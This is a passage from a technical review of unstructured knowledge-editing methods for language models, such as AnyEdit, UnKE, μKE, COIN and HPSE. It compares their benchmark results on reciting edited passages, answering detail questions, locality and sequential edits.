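MEMIT alone barely improves on the unedited model, but with chunking it matches UnKE on the original question. Chunking adds little time. On UnKEBench, it raised the average edit time from 16.4 to 21.1 seconds for MEMIT and from 22.9 to 28.3 seconds for UnKE. Crosstalk evidently does not prevent good results when a passage has only a few chunks.

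UnKE had less room to improve on the original question, but its paraphrase scores rose by 7 points on Llama 3 and almost 16 on Qwen2.5. This may be because the later keys depend on the passage so far as well as on the question, so the question's wording may matter less once the model has begun the passage correctly. But edits are not always robust to rewording. On the CounterFact texts from AKEW, AnyEdit scored 95.9 on the original questions and only 46.0 on the paraphrases, and AnyEdit* fell from almost 100 to 45.3.

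The team also varied the chunk size and found that performance declined once chunks exceeded a certain length. This is good evidence that the splitting itself helps, because editing the whole text as one chunk would be an ordinary one-state edit. Using smaller chunks makes the edit take longer, since there are more of them and each needs its own search. The team recommends chunks of 40 tokens for most uses.

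### EditEverything and a wrong answer that scores well

To test other kinds of text, Jiang and colleagues built EditEverything, a dataset with targets of up to 458 tokens, compared with up to 156 in AKEW. The mathematics, programming and chemistry answers in EditEverything come from existing collections, while GPT-4o wrote the news items and poems so that the edited models could not have been trained on them.

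MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse on targets longer than about 30 tokens, and UnKE also got worse beyond a certain length. AnyEdit's scores stayed stable. Its largest ROUGE-L gains were 60.6% on code and 52.4% on news.

A high score here means that the model reproduced the target, which may itself be wrong. One of the team's own examples asks for the value of log_y(x⁴), given that log_x(y³) = 2. The solution takes three lines:

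- log_x(y³) = 2 means that y³ = x².
- Squaring both sides gives y⁶ = x⁴.
- Therefore log_y(x⁴) = 6.

With x = 8 and y = 4, for instance, y³ and x² are both 64, and 8⁴ = 4,096 = 4⁶.

The target answer in the dataset, 3/8, is wrong because the solution replaces log_y(x⁴) with 1/log_x(y⁴). The reciprocal rule swaps the base and the argument, so the exponent should have stayed with x. After an AnyEdit edit, Qwen2.5 7B repeated the faulty solution almost word for word. After an edit with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, it reached the correct answer, 6, by sound reasoning. Jiang and colleagues present the AnyEdit output as the success and the other two as failures.

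In a narrow sense they are right, since an editor is meant to install the target, and all the targets in CounterFact are false. But ROUGE-L penalised two correct solutions for differing from a wrong one, so these scores cannot show that editing improves a model's mathematics. The example also suggests that some items need no edit. The dataset also includes questions about the sum of the first 100 odd numbers and the oxidation state of nitrogen in ammonium nitrate. A model that can already solve such a problem learns only a particular wording from the edit.

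### Later ways of handling chunks

AnyEdit optimises each state for its own chunk and ignores the effect on later ones, although the first altered state remains in the context for the whole passage. Su and colleagues try to correct this with μKE, short for Matryoshka Unstructured Knowledge Editing, after the Russian nesting dolls. With three chunks, the search for the first state minimises

−⅓ [ λ₁ log P(Y₁) + λ₂ log P(Y₁, Y₂) + λ₃ log P(Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) ]

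where every probability is conditional on the question. If all the weights λ equal 1, the first chunk counts three times, the second twice and the third once. The emphasis falls on the early chunks because later searches can still improve the later ones. μKE then adjusts each λ by comparing gradients. A longer target gets more weight if improving it would push the state in a different direction from improving the first chunk. The team also tried optimising all the states at once, which worked less well.

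Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, measure the unedited model's uncertainty about each token of the target (its entropy). They find that uncertain tokens are harder to edit and are more often names, nouns and other content words. DynEdit changes the chunking by moving its window forward in smaller steps through uncertain stretches, so that successive windows overlap there. It also gives uncertain tokens more weight in the search.

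The table compares the UnKEBench scores of the versions built on MEMIT for original and paraphrase questions. BLEU counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with the target. The AnyEdit scores come from a re-run by Su and colleagues and are lower than those originally reported.

| Model and method | BLEU: original | BLEU: paraphrase | ROUGE-L: original | ROUGE-L: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
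| Llama 3 8B: AnyEdit | 77.9 | 66.3 | 90.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3 8B: μKE | 90.2 | 76.7 | 91.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 8B: DynEdit | 91.6 | 80.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: AnyEdit | 86.9 | 64.9 | 91.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: μKE | 96.3 | 75.4 | 97.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: DynEdit | 96.0 | 77.5 | 96.8 | 78.6 |

Both methods clearly improve how well Qwen2.5 recites the passage. On Llama 3, BLEU rises a lot, but ROUGE-L rises only slightly on the original question and falls on the paraphrase, so it is unclear whether the edits generalise better. μKE used smaller chunks than AnyEdit in these tests, 30 tokens for Llama 3 and 20 for Qwen2.5, which may explain part of its lead. When Su and colleagues gave all methods 20-token chunks, μKE's BLEU scores still varied least with target length.

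*AnyEdit++* keeps AnyEdit's search and weight update but splits the text at peaks in token surprisal, −log P(token | preceding text). It divides a text of L tokens into about L/40 chunks, which start at the highest peaks. In one mathematics answer, a fixed window cut between "the product of" and "2 and 3", while the new method cut at the end of the sentence. Tian and colleagues expected such cuts to give less similar keys and therefore less crosstalk. On EditEverything, the average similarity between chunks of the same text fell from 0.594 to 0.509. That figure compares embeddings of the text, but heatmaps of the keys in Llama 3.1 show the same tendency.

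The gains are moderate. Average BLEU on EditEverything rose from 72.6 to 75.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 81.8 to 85.3 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 42.3 to 50.1 on Llama 2 7B. Code benefited most on Llama 2, where its score rose from 50.8 to 70.5, as one might expect, since a badly placed cut can split an expression.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *ManiEdit* that neither fixed windows nor surprisal peaks account for how easy a key is to edit. They cut the text at tokens whose keys have a high leverage score, kᵀΣ⁻¹k, where Σ describes the distribution of ordinary keys. The score is essentially the denominator in ROME's formula. A key with a high score points in a direction that is rare among ordinary keys, so changing the weights to return a new value for it disturbs everything else less.

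Better chunks may matter less than these comparisons suggest. Tian and colleagues also tested FT-UKE, a method based on fine-tuning, on EditEverything. It achieved an average BLEU of 99.9 on Llama 3.1 and 99.5 on Qwen2.5, far above AnyEdit++, and cutting its texts at surprisal peaks added only 0.05 points. However, these scores measure only how well a model reproduces the target, not how much the edit damages its other knowledge. Limiting that damage is the main reason to use a locate-then-edit method.

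## What an edited model knows, forgets and can absorb

A model may recite the passage about George Rankin word for word and still be unable to say how many terms he served on the city council. UnKE's score of 42.5 on the UnKEBench sub-questions suggests this gap. When Deng and colleagues used IKE to put the passage in the prompt instead, the score was 94.6.

They object that IKE turns the test into reading comprehension, which they call akin to "cheating", because the model's own knowledge doesn't change. They are right if editing means changing the model. But Llama 2 7B scored 94.6 when given the text, so bad questions explain little of UnKE's shortfall. UnKE's 42.5 did beat the other editors (LoRA scored 34.5, MEMIT 26.4 and ROME 24.4), but without a score for the unedited model, it is unclear how much of the 42.5 came from the edit.

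### Questions about details

*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that baseline for newer models. The table gives its ROUGE-L results on the UnKEBench sub-questions, including those for COIN, the method it proposes. Recall is the share of the expected answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's reply. The F1 score also penalises extra words.

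| Method | Llama 3 8B: F1 | Llama 3 8B: recall | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.5 | 22.9 | 13.4 | 24.0 |
| UnKE | 17.1 | 24.0 | 14.1 | 25.3 |
| AnyEdit | 13.6 | 19.7 | 14.1 | 24.9 |
| AlphaEdit on triples | 31.6 | 39.7 | 24.5 | 39.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.0 | 57.3 | 31.0 | 71.8 |
| COIN | 44.5 | 64.6 | 35.3 | 75.7 |

By this measure, UnKE and AnyEdit taught the models almost nothing about the details. F1 would also be low if the edited models had answered every sub-question by reciting the passage, but recall would then be high, because the expected answers mostly come straight from the text. Recall stayed close to the unedited model's, so the edited models neither answered the questions nor recited the passage.

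Zhou and colleagues skipped the extraction step and turned the test questions into triples, so AlphaEdit received exactly the facts it would be tested on. It still did worse than fine-tuning on the raw text, probably because triples about one person clash.

The gap between UnKE's 17.1 and its earlier 42.5 is hard to explain. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues say that they can broadly reproduce the published results, and that theirs differ because they ask sub-questions instead of asking for the whole text, but Deng and colleagues asked sub-questions too. The two teams used different models, and one scored factual correctness while the other scored word overlap. Zhou and colleagues also set aside five items for few-shot prompting, as worked examples for the model to imitate. Extra text before a question changes the hidden state at the end of the question, which could weaken an edit that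 depends on that state.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report results between these in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each reply contained the expected fact. After an UnKE edit, 38.5% of replies did on Llama 3.1 8B, 25.3% on Qwen2.5 7B and 6.5% on Gemma 2 9B. AnyEdit reached 46.3%, 30.6% and 28.1%. They made the edits harder by pairing each passage with a general request, such as "Introduce the novel The Firm by John Grisham", instead of the benchmark's more specific question. Still, all three teams found that a model edited with UnKE or AnyEdit fails on most of the details.

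### Details that depend on the text before them

Fine-tuned models also fail to recall many details, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to what they call context reliance. Training on a passage teaches the model to predict each word from everything before it. Suppose a text gives Messi's date of birth and then says he won the 2022 World Cup. The model learns the second fact with the first in its context, so it may fail to recall the win when a later question about 2022 doesn't mention the date of birth.

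The team fine-tuned models on AKEW texts and sorted the test questions by where the answer appeared in the text. ROUGE scores were up to 56% lower for facts late in a text than for facts at the start. Another possible cause of this decline is that closing sentences are often vague. For example, in an UnKEBench passage about an organist, the first expected answer is "Over 20 years" and the last is a long phrase about dedication to the craft.

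A second test by Zhou and colleagues is more convincing. They put the original preceding text back in front of each question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer for late facts then almost recovered. Some of this recovery may have another cause, since a page about someone's life makes many answers easier to guess even for an unedited model. But the result suggests that the edit had stored facts that the question alone failed to retrieve.

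Their theoretical argument uses a simple transformer that attends to two tokens, one relevant to the fact and one that merely happens to be in the context. One step of gradient descent ties the new answer to both. If the model attends to them equally and the learning rate is 0.8, the new answer scores 0.8 and the old one 0.5 when both tokens are present. Without the context token, the new answer drops to 0.57 and the old one rises to 0.71, so the model goes back to its old answer. The team calls context reliance an "inherent consequence" of gradient-based training. That is too strong, because the proof assumes a learning rate below 1, and by the same formulas a higher rate would make the new answer outscore the old one in both cases. In real models, however, training for 30 steps instead of 10 didn't remove the decline, and larger models showed more of it.

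COIN adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = −mean log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + α · mean KL( P(· | x₁, …, xₜ) ‖ P(· | last k tokens) ) + β · ‖(W − W₀)K₀K₀ᵀ‖²

The KL term measures the difference between the model's prediction from all the preceding text and its prediction from only the last k tokens, where k = 5 for the chat models in the table. Making the two predictions agree forces the model to predict without relying on the distant context. The last term limits changes to the edited matrix W, using K₀K₀ᵀ where ROME uses C.

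COIN reduced the drop between the first facts and the last from 41.8% to 22.9%. Simpler remedies did worse. Training on each sentence separately helped late facts a little but hurt early ones, perhaps because pronouns such as "he" no longer referred to anyone. Training on paraphrases of the passage lowered scores at every position. COIN's advantage is less clear on base models, which have had no chat training. On the base version of Llama 3, it raised the sub-question score only from 54.6 to 56.6.

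Five tokens often don't identify whom a sentence is about. If a model learns to continue "his parents," with one couple's names regardless of who "he" is, it has learned something false about everyone else. Liu and colleagues found possible signs of such damage in Llama 3.1, which scored 35.0% on MMLU after a COIN edit, compared with 67.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But they had no official code and wrote their own version of COIN, and the gap on Qwen2.5 was only about four points.

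Context reliance is also an account of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures of UnKE and AnyEdit to those methods tying the passage to one particular question, and did not show that context reliance explains those failures.

### Combining edited facts

Knowing a fact also means being able to reason with it. Liu and colleagues call an edit composable if the model can both pick out single facts and combine several. In one of their tests, one passage states that Louis XV practised Christian Science and another that Ibn Saud founded it. The edited model must name the founder of Louis XV's religion. Qwen2.5, edited with AnyEdit, wrote about French Catholicism instead of answering Ibn Saud.

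Even models that had learned the separate facts often failed to combine them. With the team's version of COIN, Llama 3.1 answered 75.7% of the single-fact questions but only 12.0% of the combined ones, although it got three attempts at each, in different wordings. Its score of 73.4% on the details of UnKEBench is also less impressive than it looks, because it often recited the whole text whatever the question was. Its answers to different questions about the same passage were therefore nearly identical.

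The team's remedy, HPSE, starts from the condition that Deng and colleagues dismissed as cheating, in which an unedited copy of the model has the passage in its prompt. This copy acts as the teacher. The model being edited, the student, writes its own introduction to the subject without the passage in its prompt, and training pulls its prediction at each word towards the teacher's. This works poorly on its own because a student that hasn't learned the new facts soon drifts off topic, where the teacher has little to correct. HPSE therefore inserts the teacher's preferred token when the teacher gives it a probability that is above 0.3 and at least 7.4 times the student's. The loss also includes ordinary training on the passage. The teacher supplied 26.8% of the tokens in the first round, and that share fell to 1.7% within three rounds.

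Adding HPSE to LoRA on Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on UnKEBench detail questions from 46.6% to 58.5% and on combined questions from 32.0% to 54.7%. Self-teaching plus ordinary training reached 51.3% on the combined questions without the teacher's interventions, so most of that gain doesn't depend on them. Answers to different detail questions remained about as repetitive as before, so HPSE hasn't stopped the model from reciting.

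### Fine-tuning with the loss on every token

Ordinary fine-tuning scores very poorly in the UnKE and AnyEdit papers, even though it may teach more details than either method. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, a paper from Soochow University, attributes these scores largely to how the usual baseline, FT-L, computes its loss at a single token. That can be enough for a short answer such as "Paris", but it provides almost no training signal for the rest of a 100-token passage.

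The team tested this on Llama 3 8B with the AKEW texts, training one MLP matrix in one layer. ROUGE-L on the original questions rose from 12.2 to almost 100 when the loss was computed on every token of the passage instead of one token, with nothing else changed. Formatting the question in the model's usual chat format also raised the paraphrase score for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 33.1 to 75.2.

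The table compares the best recipe, FT-UKE, with other editors on UnKEBench. All scores are ROUGE-L. For locality, they compare the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit. AnyEdit is run with the settings of AnyEdit*.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: paraphrase | Llama 3 8B: locality | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Qwen2.5 7B: paraphrase | Qwen2.5 7B: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
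| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 38.2 | 34.2 | 61.9 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 90.5 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| AnyEdit* | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 97.0 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 97.0 | 41.4 |

AnyEdit* does worse on paraphrases here than in the results of Jiang and colleagues, but FT-UKE also beats their figures for AnyEdit*, by 11 points on Llama 3 and 14 on Qwen2.5. So a model can learn to recite a passage for any wording of the question without a specialized editing method. Such a method might still disturb the model's other answers less, but even that is uncertain. FT-UKE has worse locality than AnyEdit* on UnKEBench, but better locality on the AKEW texts with Llama 3 (48.5 compared with 43.3).

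### Changed wording or lost knowledge

The locality scores come from data that the Soochow team added to both benchmarks. Each edit comes with a Wikipedia passage on a related topic that shares no stated facts with the edit, a passage on a random topic, and a short unrelated fact. The team compares the model's output for each with its output before the edit, so an unedited model scores 100.

By this measure, every editor changes a great deal. On Llama 3, ROUGE-L scores fell by 37 to 52 points, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 points after the same edits. The team correctly concludes that its own data is the more sensitive test, but which editors appear most harmful also depends on the test. FT-UKE lost the least on MMLU and almost the most on ROUGE-L. AnyEdit* lost the most on MMLU, but its answers stayed closest to the originals in embedding similarity.

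A likely reason is that much of the change is in wording. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" state the same fact, yet their ROUGE-L score is 67. In a long answer, one different word early on can change the rest without making it false. Deng and colleagues measured correctness directly, with questions about unrelated facts. The unedited Llama 2 scored 72.0 and the UnKE-edited model 71.0, which suggests little loss of knowledge.

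The new data still has some use. AnyEdit* changed the answers on related passages more than on random ones (52.7 compared with 59.4 on Llama 3, where lower means more change), as one would expect if edits also affect nearby topics. A test that checked whether those answers were true would be better than either.

The small MMLU losses may not hold for every model either. Liu and colleagues tested UnKE and AnyEdit with the official code and default settings. After single edits, Qwen3 8B scored 32.6% on MMLU with UnKE and 30.2% with AnyEdit, compared with 69.0% with LoRA. Guessing would give about 25%, so the UnKE and AnyEdit edits seem to have severely damaged the model. Qwen2.5 scored 68.6% with UnKE and 67.0% with AnyEdit, so settings that are safe for one model can evidently do serious harm to another.

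### How many passages one model can take

All the results so far come from models that received one edit request and were then reset to their original weights. A useful editor would have to insert many passages, either in a batch or in sequence, and keep them.

UnKE handles moderate batches well. When Deng and colleagues inserted 64 passages at once into Llama 2, ROUGE-L on the original questions stayed at 99.5 and the sub-question score at 42.9. The score on paraphrased questions fell from 77.7 to 60.5. The team calls this a slight reduction, which understates a drop of 17 points.

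The Soochow team went up to 100 AKEW texts on Llama 3. The table gives ROUGE-L on the original questions, then on paraphrases.

| Method | 1 text | 10 texts | 50 texts | 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 98.0 / 34.1 | 98.3 / 32.7 | 97.9 / 28.5 | 75.4 / 25.6 |
| AnyEdit* | 100.0 / 43.3 | 99.8 / 39.0 | 48.8 / 31.8 | 45.3 / 31.4 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.0 / 75.2 | 67.6 / 26.5 | 47.4 / 29.1 | 23.5 / 18.0 |
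| FT-UKE | 100.0 / 65.5 | 99.8 / 63.0 | 99.7 / 50.3 | 99.7 / 49.2 |

AnyEdit* breaks down earlier than UnKE, perhaps because one layer has to produce several altered states for each passage. High locality means little by itself, because a method can achieve it by hardly editing the model, as MEMIT did with 100 texts. MEMIT's locality rose from 55.7 with one text to 88.1 with 100, but at 100 texts it scored 18.7 on the original questions, barely above the unedited model's 15.7.

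Sequential edits are much harder. Liu and colleagues inserted up to 100 passages one after another, then tested the details of all of them. These are the percentages of correct answers on Qwen2.5, and COIN is again the team's own version.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 25.3 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| AnyEdit | 30.6 | 18.4 | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| COIN | 53.4 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 |
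| Fine-tuning one matrix | 23.1 | 29.8 | 35.4 | 25.9 |
| The same with HPSE | 30.9 | 41.4 | 34.1 | 30.7 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 38.0 | 36.3 | 16.1 |
| LoRA with HPSE | 58.5 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 28.3 |

Plain fine-tuning scored higher after 50 edits than after 1, which suggests that these figures are noisy, but UnKE's collapse is far too large to be noise. Deng and colleagues had found UnKE the most stable of the methods they tested over 64 sequential edits, although all declined. The ability to combine facts declines even more. On Qwen3, LoRA with HPSE averaged 66.4% on single-fact and combined questions after one request and 10.4% after 50.

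UnKE's loss function may explain why it handles a batch of edits much better than a sequence. In a batch, the loss includes the target states for all the passages, so layer 7 is trained to fit them all at once. When edits are made in sequence, each one retrains the same layer, with no term in the loss to preserve the passages learned earlier. Anyone using UnKE to add passages over time would therefore probably do better to keep the original model and edit it again with the whole collection each time, at least while the collection stays below about 50 to 100 passages.
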